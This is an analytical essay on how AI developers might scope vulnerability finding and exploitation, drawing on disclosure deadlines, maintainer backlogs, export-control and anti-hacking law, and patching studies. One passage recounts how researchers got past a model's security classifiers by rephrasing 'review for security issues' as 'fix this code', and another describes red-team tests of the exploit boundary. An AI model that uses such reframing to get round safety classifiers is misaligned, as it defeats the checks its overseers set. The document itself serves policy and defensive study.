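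Thirty days is tight even for a well-run project. OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, found a serious memory flaw in curl, which Anthropic reported on 15 September 2026. curl's security team confirmed it within hours and shortened the release schedule by two weeks. The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report. According to Silvanovich, vendors warned Project Zero that some companies will stop trying to meet a deadline if they can't reach it. Project Zero is therefore phasing in its shorter deadline over more than a year, while Anthropic's takes effect about six weeks after the announcement.

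Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and sets a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It also commits Anthropic to agreeing on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch of findings. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the new deadlines don't cover findings no human has reviewed, and that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them.

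### More reports than anyone can fix

The strain is easiest to see in the figures from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and from Anthropic's own scans of open-source code. Anthropic publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it looked like this:

| Stage | Findings |
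|---|---|
| Claude models proposed | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received after that review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94% of the candidates they reviewed to be real, although that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely ever to fix. Accuracy is a smaller problem than the backlog. The firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six, and fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had gone on to a maintainer. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the rate.

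Ruiz's earlier *Project Glasswing update* recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches around late May. By November, the patched share had doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number of reported but unpatched flaws had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The comparison is rough because the November totals leave out many duplicates, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, and recent reports have had little time to lead to a patch. Even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion that the backlog is growing faster than people can clear it.

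Anthropic has had trouble meeting its own deadlines as a result. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication, with 168 more due in the next month. In November, Anthropic was still holding overdue high- and critical-severity reports, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. This lenience is understandable, because publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws would do little to protect users. But a deadline loses much of its force when the finder produces more reports than anyone can act on.

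Better reports have made maintainers' work harder. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that reports of crashes made up by AI tools, common in earlier years, have practically gone, and that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. A plausible report takes hours to days to assess, according to Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), whereas a fabricated one is quick to dismiss once someone notices that the function it names doesn't exist. The talk also cites an estimate by the security firm Contrast Security that an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to triage at half an hour each.

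Much of that time goes on request (e), deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability. When OSS Scanner examined curl, it returned 45 findings. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as plain bugs. One finding was backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about. A scope that makes a model vague about whether an attacker could use a bug adds to the maintainer's work, because the maintainer then has to treat every bug as a possible emergency.

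Linux has the same problem on a larger scale. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same tools kept reporting the same bugs (TechRadar, *Almost entirely unmanageable*). A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers suggests a similar problem, though it asked about code contributions, not vulnerability reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of the largest projects now worry most about burning out.

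Both projects have responded by giving up some secrecy. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, and keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg estimates that over 90% of past submissions fell below high severity, and admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit such flaws. The kernel is stricter about the reproducer, the dangerous part of a report. Anyone who finds a bug with AI help must treat the bug as public, but must not post the reproducer and should send it only if a maintainer asks.

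The kernel's rule applies the same uplift test, which its maintainers reached for their own reasons. If a widely available tool can find a bug, keeping the bug secret protects nobody. The reproducer stays private because it still saves an attacker some work. For an AI developer, this supports allowing (d), the search for more unchecked copies, at least when the flaws are the kind other tools also find. It also suggests that the model should provide patches along with the list, since forty suspicious lines without fixes would add to a queue that is already too long.

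### The EU's reporting clock

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of products with digital parts, requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements begin on 11 December 2027.

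These duties don't apply to a volunteer who gives the parser away outside any business, but they do apply to a phone maker that ships it. From December 2027, the phone maker must also tell the maintainer about any vulnerability it finds in the parser and share the code for any fix it has written. The maintainer could get useful patches from this, or could just have more email to read.

The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who crashes their own copy of the parser therefore doesn't trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, however good the proof of concept is. During drafting, dozens of security experts objected that the duty would give government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws that could be stolen or used for spying. The final text lets the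 national teams delay passing a report on in exceptional cases. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the first agency to receive the report still learns of the flaw before most users can fix it.

### When research is legal

Disclosure norms guide researchers' conduct but don't protect them from prosecution. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and for decades researchers worried that a careful test could break it. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline to prosecute under the Act when the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research.

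The Justice Department's charging policy defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make that class of device or service safer for its users. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners isn't covered, even if they call it research. The protection is limited because the policy guides only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors and private companies can still bring cases, and a defendant can't rely on the policy in court.

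Copyright law raised a separate problem because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted software, even on a device they own. Since 2015 the Librarian of Congress has granted an exemption for good-faith security research, and the Justice Department took its definition of such research largely from that exemption. The research must involve a lawfully acquired device, or a system whose owner or operator has agreed. The exemption covers bypassing a lock but not supplying tools to do so, and it lapses every three years unless the Librarian renews it. The next renewal is under way, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed 28 September 2026 as the deadline for comments on the petitions.

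Hardly any of this affects someone working on the image parser. The code is open and has no access control to bypass, and (a) to (f) need only a private copy. The legal risk begins when someone uses the result of (f) on a computer found through (g). The law is more permissive here than any AI developer's scope, for a fairly good reason. A prosecutor decides after the event, with logs and messages as evidence of what the person did and intended, while a model has to decide beforehand with little more than the prompt. Copying the legal definition of good faith into a scope would bring back the test of stated intent.

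### Export control and "intrusion software"

The rule-makers who came closest to the AI developer's problem were the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control and then put the lists into their own export laws. In December 2013, worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments, they added a category for *intrusion software*. The definition has two parts, and software must meet both:

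- someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures;
- it extracts or alters data, or it changes a program's normal path of execution so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside.

This definition goes by content, and it describes an attack tool fairly well. It doesn't cover the picture that only crashes the parser, since the crash neither takes data nor runs anyone's instructions. It would usually cover code that takes control of the program, which is request (f).

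The members controlled the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the "technology", or know-how, for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The control on know-how caused trouble because a good vulnerability report very often explains how to develop an exploit. If the parser's maintainer lived abroad and the researcher emailed them an explanation of how an attacker could get from the overflow to control of the machine, which is request (e), the email could count as a controlled export.

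Under a draft rule the US Commerce Department published in May 2015, exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused one for products with zero-day exploit capabilities. The department received almost 300 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to continue its normal security work. Companies with staff from several countries had a further problem, because US law can treat sharing information with a foreign colleague as an export, even within the same office. Others objected that people responding to a live attack need to share samples within hours, while a licence takes weeks. These objections were sound, because the draft would have slowed down the people fixing flaws, while a spyware company outside the participating countries could have carried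 on as before.

The department never adopted that draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they agreed on a repair, and they left the definition of intrusion software alone. They exempted two activities from the controls on know-how instead:

- *vulnerability disclosure*: identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it;
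- *cyber incident response*: exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

An explanation of an overflow is therefore not controlled when it goes to the parser's maintainer, but the same explanation may still need a licence when it goes to a company that sells spyware. After four years of argument, the members had not found wording that would separate the two cases by content alone.

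The United States put the result into law with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which it published in October 2021 and brought into force in March 2022. The exception allows most exports of the controlled items without a licence, but restricts who can receive them. It excludes embargoed countries and, with a few exceptions, government users in many other countries. It also generally excludes private recipients in countries such as China, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Exporters may not use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect a computer system without its owner's authorisation. US export law also does not cover published information, so an exploit posted publicly can be exempt from rules that would apply to the same code in a private message.

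In June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all customers, and the government lifted the controls before the end of the month, as Ruiz describes. The order concerned who could use the whole model. Wassenaar is a more useful guide to writing a scope because its members had to sort individual pieces of information.

### What a model can observe

Most of these rules depend on who authorised the work or who receives the result, and a single request seldom contains reliable evidence of either.

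| Rule | What it turns on | What a model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar definition, 2013 | Content | What the code does, but not what someone designed it for |
| Wassenaar exemptions, 2017 | Recipient and purpose | Little, unless the model sends the report itself |
| US licence exception | Recipient and authorisation | Neither, beyond what the user claims |
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Authorisation, purpose and care taken | Sometimes the care taken |
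| DMCA exemption | Ownership or the owner's consent, and purpose | Neither |
| Coordinated disclosure | Recipient and timing | Whether a public fix exists, if the model can search for it |
| Kernel rule for bugs found with AI | Recipient, separately for each part of the report | Where the model is about to put each part |

A model can see content, and it could apply the test in the second part of the Wassenaar definition, which is whether the code makes the program run instructions from outside. For the image parser, this test cleanly separates (c) from (f). It works less well for flaws that only leak data, because even the smallest demonstration of a leak has to extract some. A developer who relied on content alone would also repeat the mistake of 2013, since a detailed answer to (e) has the same content whoever reads it.

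Authorisation has to come from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on identity, use case, security practices and defensive impact. Export licensing works similarly, since someone checks the customer before the goods leave. Inside a conversation, a model can usually detect, at most, that a task has moved from a local copy to somebody's live address, which is a good time to become stricter.

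The recipient is even harder to control, because whoever gets an answer can forward it. Developers can partly get around this by controlling what leaves the system. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which the model works in the background and the customer receives only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. Customers can't ask for an exploit because they can't prompt the model. This is close to ideal for maintenance, since the maintainer wanted a patch, but it doesn't help someone who needs to ask follow-up questions about a puzzling crash.

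Rules about recipients can also be too strict. Glasswing's terms at first limited what its partners could share, and in May 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic loosened the terms, and The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* noted that financial regulators had been privately pressing for the same change. A small company running the affected software needed the warning as much as the partners did and was less likely to find the flaw itself.

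The recipient of a bug report is easier to identify when an agent files it, because the agent has access to the destination. The kernel's documentation already relies on this in its instructions for AI assistants. An assistant must verify the bug, write and build a fix, and prepare a plain-text report. It must also list the recipients separately, so that the patch goes to the maintainers and the public mailing list, while the report and the reproducer go only to the maintainers. The image parser's maintainer could likewise ask for the fix to go in the public repository and for the image that triggers the crash to be withheld until most users have updated. A model can follow that instruction without identifying the maintainer.

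## Deciding how much vulnerability finding to allow

When the parser's maintainer asks a model to fix the overflow, which is request (b), somebody has already found the flaw. Request (d), the search for more unchecked copies, asks for flaws that nobody has reported. A developer could draw the line in four places:

| Scope | (b) Fix this flaw | (d) Search for more | (f) Write code that takes control |
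|---|---|---|---|
| Block all searching | Unclear, since a fix requires some searching | Block | Block |
| Allow repair of flaws already identified | Allow | Block | Block |
| Allow finding what other models can find | Allow | Depends on the flaw | Block |
| Allow all finding, block exploitation | Allow | Allow | Block |

### Repair without searching

Claude Fable 5 launched with a near-ban on searching for vulnerabilities. In its June post on redeploying the model, Anthropic listed finding security vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers block. Amazon researchers got past those classifiers mostly by asking the model to fix code. According to an account by the security researcher Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), they used open-source code with known CVEs and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but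 agreed to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that test the patches.

Moussouris argues that nobody can remove a model's ability to find vulnerabilities without making it worse at fixing bugs. This is very probably right, because a repaired file differs from the original exactly where the flaws were, so anyone who compares the two can find the flaws that the model refused to list. A ban on searching for vulnerabilities therefore has to cover repair as well, or it will block little more than requests that mention security.

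It is easier to limit the model to flaws that somebody has already identified. The user has to supply a crash, a CVE number or a scanner's warning, which the model can often check by running the code. Request (b) clearly meets this requirement. But once the patch is public, anyone can read the added comparison, guess that the same programmer forgot it elsewhere, and search the rest of the parser with another tool. A maintainer who fixes one copy of the flaw but can't look for the others has shown attackers what to look for while leaving the other copies in place. Users can also stretch the rule by reporting only that "something in this file overflows", so that the model has to search for the flaw before it can fix it.

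### The high-uplift rule

Anthropic's compromise for Fable 5, published in July 2026, was to block *high-uplift vulnerability finding*, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. The company also aimed to block the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top security experts can identify. These two criteria could conflict once several public models can find flaws that used to need a top expert, because the first would allow Fable to look for them and the second wouldn't. Anthropic seems to favour the first, since it considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix whatever many other models can find.

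Anthropic's case for allowing any vulnerability discovery is that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. A patch protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker who reads the report still has to build an exploit and find a machine to use it on. Security researchers have long held, for this reason, that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm. Anthropic also quotes the US government's view that responsible disclosure is nearly always "clearly in the national interest".

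But this argument holds only if whoever finds the flaw also discloses it. If an attacker runs (d) on the parser, nobody tells the maintainer and the defenders gain nothing. In theory, the uplift limit covers that case, because when many models can find a flaw, the attacker could have found it without Fable, and the maintainer has a fair chance of finding it too.

Suppose that (d) turns up two flaws in the image parser. The first is another copy without a length check, twenty lines below the original. The second appears only when a picture's width and height are so large that their product overflows the variable that holds it, and only if code in a different file has set an unusual colour depth. Any current coding model would probably find the first flaw, but perhaps only the newest would find the second. Under the high-uplift rule, the model should report the first and withhold the second,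 so the maintainer would release a parser that seems free of flaws but still contains the second one.

Falling back to an older model avoids having to judge each flaw. On most interfaces, a blocked request to Fable goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the maintainer gets whatever flaws Opus 4.8 can find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 concludes on this basis that the public model gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. However, the maintainer loses the better model for the whole search, including the easy parts.

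### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, tricking a model into finding the Java logging flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would rank at the bottom of the company's severity scale today. A model provides uplift only when it can find flaws that other available tools can't. Anthropic assumes that the model could find Log4Shell at both dates, but that other tools could not find it in 2021 and now can.

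The rule is harder to apply than this makes it look. Log4Shell entered *O* because people published it and scanner makers then wrote checks for it. Nobody has done either for an unreported flaw in the image parser, so it enters *O* when some other model becomes good enough to find it, and nobody announces when that happens.

Log4Shell also shows how the value of finding a flaw and the value of exploiting it can move in opposite directions. Just after the flaw was published, help finding it was useless because its location was public, but help exploiting it was very valuable because so many servers still lacked the patch. Anthropic evidently still worries about exploitation. When it tests Fable 5.1's safeguards against an automated attacker, the tasks include exploiting Log4Shell, almost five years after the flaw became public.

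### Testing the rule

Even after someone has found a flaw, it is hard to say how difficult it was to find. A reviewer who already knows about the flaw will naturally show other models the right files and ask whether anything is wrong with them. That is much easier than finding the flaw in a whole codebase, so retests tend to make flaws look easier to find than they were.

The answer also depends on the tools around the model. Korda and Evron ran their bug-finding system OpenAnt on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are well behind current models, and still found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects. OpenAnt looks for outside data that reaches a dangerous operation without proper checks. It isn't built to find missing functions or errors caused by several components interacting. An old model with good tools may therefore do well on some kinds of flaw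 and badly on others. A developer that compares models only without such tools will overestimate how much its own model adds in finding the kind of flaw the tools are built for.

It is also unclear which models count as "widely available". According to CyberScoop, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the June export order, arguing that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" compared with the other frontier models they use. While Fable 5 was offline, Resilient Cyber reported, the Chinese company 360 Security Technology unveiled tools that it claimed had reached parity. Anthropic would need access to those tools to test the claim, and accepting it would widen Fable's scope even though the model itself had not changed. A competitor's model with strong safeguards is a poor baseline because attackers can't use it freely,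 so it would be better to use a model with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards.

Retesting is also slow. Anthropic's review of the Amazon report took about two weeks and involved eight other models, while a classifier has to decide while the user waits. The high-uplift rule therefore makes more sense as a periodic check on a whole model than as a test for each request. Before a release, a developer can measure how far ahead the model is at finding flaws in general, then allow or restrict vulnerability finding as a whole.

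### Allowing discovery but not exploitation

Anthropic soon moved in that direction with Claude Opus 5, and later Fable 5.1, which let any user search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocked exploit development. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes the reasoning from that model's system card, which is that identifying bugs is a core part of writing secure software, so allowing it will lead both engineers and hobbyists to release fewer new vulnerabilities. Under this scope, the parser's maintainer can learn about both flaws, including the hard one.

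Anthropic's tests support drawing the line there. One test uses about 830 entry points, or ways to feed data into a program, in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hints about where the flaws are. It receives partial credit for causing a memory-safety crash and full credit for taking control of what the program does next. Another test starts from known crashes in Firefox and counts working exploits. All the results come from tests with safeguards off.

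| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects: trials with at least a crash | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Open-source projects: full control | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials | 245 | 221 | 131 |

The three models are equally good at finding flaws but differ widely in how well they exploit them. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks and regards the model's gains as a by-product of broader improvements. This fits Moussouris's argument. Models seem to get better at finding flaws as they get better at programming, but their ability to exploit flaws may depend more on training that a developer can leave out. One model is weak evidence for this, but if it is true, it would be a strong reason to put the boundary at exploitation.

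Once anyone could use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, it became one of the widely available models against which others are compared. On these numbers, Fable 5.1 gives an attacker little new help with finding flaws. However, the test is less informative about subtle flaws, because any crash counts and two models with the same score may have found different crashes. Mythos 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 at rediscovering published flaws suggests that some gap remains. Anthropic has in effect accepted that the public will get some high-uplift findings, even though the system card still refers to the July categories, which list such findings as restricted.

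Outside testers checked whether the new boundary holds. The firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 scenarios, each with a single file that contained a known vulnerability. Fable 5.1 identified the flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic's policy permits, but it produced no working exploit. Four sessions run by another firm, Trajectory Labs, each ended with a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps in all four.

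### Source code and compiled programs

Fable 5.1 still blocks vulnerability finding in compiled binaries. A binary is the set of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code, and most commercial software companies give their customers only the binary. Anthropic's reason is that searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique, used by attackers who can't get the source. Kelly reports in *Claude Fable 5.1* that Anthropic redirects such scans to its Opus models.

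Whether code is source or binary is partly a stand-in for who owns it. The October version of Anthropic's page on verified access made this explicit, telling all users they could look for vulnerabilities in "your own source code". The stand-in is useless for the image parser, Linux and OpenSSL, because they are open source and an attacker can download exactly what the maintainers have. The restriction better protects companies that keep their source private, since their engineers can search it with Fable while outsiders have only the binary.

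Searching a binary also generally takes more expertise than searching source code, because compiling usually removes variable names, comments and other clues to what the code is for. A model that searches binaries well therefore saves an attacker more work. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed, including one that remotely puts Windows machines out of service. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the model presumably worked from the compiled program.

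The distinction between source code and machine code is practical because it is visible in the prompt, whereas ownership and difficulty are not. The scope still needs a rule for decompiled code, which a tool has translated from machine code back into something resembling source code.

It mostly misjudges people who are responsible for software but don't have the source code. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer closed years ago. A phone maker may receive the image parser in a supplier's compiled library and want to check it for the overflow. Anthropic concedes that some people search binaries for innocent reasons. Fable 5's classifiers even blocked ProgramBench, a benchmark in which models reconstruct a compiled program, and Digital Applied (2026) notes that Anthropic reported no score for the model on it.

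Verified access could help these people. Individuals and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme, Defense Access. Its listed uses include vulnerability triage and malware analysis, which often involves binaries. Searching binaries for new flaws isn't listed, so the hospital would have to ask whether it's allowed.

People who do have the source can also use Claude Security, one of the Anthropic products that deliver results without direct access to the model. It scans code that the customer owns and returns each finding with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Anthropic began running these scans on Mythos 5 in August, before it let the public use Fable for the same work. Customers still get the list of flaws that (d) would produce, so it matters who they are. Having a copy of an open-source parser in their repository doesn't show that they maintain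 it.

### When fixes lag behind discovery

Some security professionals doubt that more discovery helps defenders. Security Point Break (2026) quotes OWASP founder Jeff Williams as saying that AI is making discovery "an industrial-scale activity" while most organisations "still remediate at human speed". Anthropic's growing disclosure backlog supports this. A leaked report from that backlog is as useful to an attacker as a flaw they found themselves.

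A vulnerability remains dangerous after a fix is published. Cohen, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, said that Mythos Preview could build a working exploit from a disclosed vulnerability in less than a day, while organisations can take weeks to install patches. In Cohen's view, "no classifier closes" that gap. Anthropic doesn't dispute the general picture, and its *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) predicted in April that within 24 months AI models would find vast numbers of long-unnoticed bugs and chain them into working exploits.

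One reply is that blocking discovery in a single model wouldn't reduce the number of flaws that attackers can find with other models. This holds only when uplift is low, as it is for the parser's missing length check but not for the subtler flaw. Cohen's numbers also support blocking (f) instead, and installing patches faster, because the danger in the gap comes from how quickly attackers exploit flaws after disclosure. Blocking (d) would prevent some disclosures, but it would leave the flaws in place for whoever found them next.

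Who does the searching matters more. When the parser's maintainer runs (d), the list of vulnerabilities goes to the person who can fix them, and the model can write the patches in the same session. If the code hasn't been released yet, no users are waiting for an update, so there is no lag. Even a well-meaning stranger who scans a thousand projects and sends in the results adds to a queue that maintainers already can't clear. A scope that permits discovery could therefore reasonably follow OpenAI's and restrict mass scanning more than searches of code that the user is editing.

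The objection is strongest for devices that will never get an update, such as an old router whose maker has gone out of business. Any flaw found in the router stays useful to attackers for as long as people keep it plugged in. Outsiders often have only the compiled software for such devices, so the restriction on binaries gives some protection, but it also keeps owners from learning that they should unplug the device.

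## Separating a proof that a bug is real from a usable exploit

If a scope lets users find flaws but not exploit them, someone has to decide where a proof of concept ends and an exploit begins. The term "proof of concept" doesn't help much, because security professionals use it for both. An account in Willison (2026) of flaws in the PHP programming language calls the attack code in circulation "exploitation proof of concepts". A safeguard that relies on the label will either block ordinary tests or let attacks through.

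For the image parser, the boundary lies somewhere between (c), the regression test, and (f), the code that takes control. Request (e), about whether an attacker could control memory, falls in the disputed area.

### What the maintainer does with the crashing picture

Meta (2025) divides the repair of a crash into four steps: analysing the record of where the program failed, finding the root cause, changing the code and verifying the change. Without the picture that triggers the crash, the parser's maintainer would have to guess which of many copying operations failed, and later whether the new check had fixed it.

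The picture also helps the maintainer decide what to fix first. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm used OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects for a week and filed 51 issues and 64 proposed code changes. It warns that maintainers must separate real vulnerabilities from "plausible-sounding false positives". A picture that crashes the parser shows within seconds that the bug is real. Maintainers usually open it in a test build with a *sanitizer*, a tool that stops the program at the first illegal use of memory. The sanitizer's report gives the line of code and whether the program was reading or writing, which helps set priorities because writing outside a buffer is usually more urgent than reading outside one.

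The regression test made from the picture may matter most years later, when somebody rewrites the copying code to make it faster and leaves out the comparison. The test passes if the parser rejects the picture with an error message. It needs no attack code, because nobody has to work out what an attacker could do after the overflow.

### Why one crashing picture isn't enough

A single crashing input is a weak test of a patch. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 repair tasks from 32 real C or C++ projects. Each agent received the source code, an input that crashed the program and the means to rebuild it. To stop agents from repeating fixes they had seen in training, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of each project and rewrote the surrounding code.

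On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the supplied crash, but the agents properly solved only 45.3% of the tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the crashes and solved 59.2% of the tasks. Sixty-seven tasks were not solved by any agent.

A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, illustrates the difference. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the compiled program then read memory it shouldn't have. An agent added a check where the crash happened, which stopped the crash but didn't fix the compiler. A similar call to a different method could still read out of bounds, and some calls that didn't crash silently used the wrong arguments.

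The parser's maintainer could get the same kind of patch. Suppose the program crashed while the user was previewing the picture. A model might add the length check only to the preview code, so the same file would still cause an overflow in the code that makes thumbnails. The maintainer would open the picture in the preview window, see an error message instead of a crash, and release the patch.

Shen and colleagues caught such patches by *fuzzing*, or running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In ten minutes, fuzzing that started from the original trigger and followed its path through the code produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four for ordinary fuzzing. The researchers also ran harmless inputs and compared the results with those of a correct fix, because some agents had stopped the crash by breaking the program. One agent removed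 an overflow from nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

A maintainer who asks a model for thirty pictures that crash the old parser, and thirty unusual ones that should open, is testing the patch properly. A safeguard that treated each new picture as further evidence of misuse would penalise good practice. The extra pictures carry some risk, since one of them may overwrite more memory than the original did, but an attacker who has the first picture can also use a fuzzer to generate variants.

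These solve rates probably understate how well a model would do on the parser. The benchmark uses only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions that were running when the program crashed, whereas the parser's missing comparison belongs where the copying starts. On the other hand, some bad patches still passed the tests. The researchers reviewed two agents' passing patches by hand and found that about 7% left the root cause partly unfixed.

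### The 26% and the 86%

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a less encouraging result in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities too recent for the models to have seen in training. The real fix for each involved several files, functions or code paths. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, both with the wider permissions their developers give verified defenders, generated 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

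1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the remaining patches removed the vulnerability without doing other damage. Another 20.1% removed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

Trail of Bits objected to the study's prompts and settings. Wheeler reports in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, that the firm found some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. By Trail of Bits' count, 86% of the patches it examined (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit.

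Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. The 86% is the share of patches that stopped one particular attack. The 26.0% is the share that closed every known route to the flaw, opened no new one and left the rest of the program alone. Trail of Bits itself calls the higher figure far too generous as a measure of repair. The gap resembles the one in *PatchBench*:

| Study | Patches that stopped the supplied trigger | Fully repaired |
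|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% of tasks |
| 1Password's patches | 86%, as counted by Trail of Bits | 26.0%, as counted by 1Password |

The 26.0% rate averages over good and bad instructions, so it is a poor estimate of what a careful maintainer would get. The rate was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. The two models also graded the patches, with people reviewing their disagreements. *PatchBench* is better evidence because Shen and colleagues mostly relied on running the patched programs.

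The study also doesn't show that people would have done better. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, points out that the study has no human comparison group, and that in the two codebases where it examined a human fix, the first attempt was also defective.

The critics have their own interests. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper criticises two of that programme's patches. *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) lists arithmetic errors and missing citations in the 1Password paper. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits, and notes that all of that paper's authors did too. In October, 1Password acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have limited what the patching tools could do.

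The dispute doesn't weaken the case for (c), since everyone involved agrees that stopping one attack doesn't prove the flaw is fixed. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs, user input could reach a component that runs it as code. Both models often stopped the supplied attack by altering particular characters in the input, but the proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

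When 1Password asked the AI companies for advice, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them instead of just inspecting them. That requires inputs that trigger the flaw, so a developer that gives this advice should let its models write those inputs.

### A contest that rewarded proofs and patches

DARPA, the US defence research agency, had to define precisely what counted as proof of a bug because it was paying prizes for such proofs. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) also had systems exploit flaws, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025). The AI Cyber Challenge gave no separate points for exploitation.

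It asked for a "proof of vulnerability" instead, which *PatchIsland* (2026) defines as an input that triggers the flaw under a given *harness*, a small program that feeds test data to one part of a larger one. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, the organisers set the scores by how much developer time each kind of answer would save:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
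| Patch | 3 to 6 |
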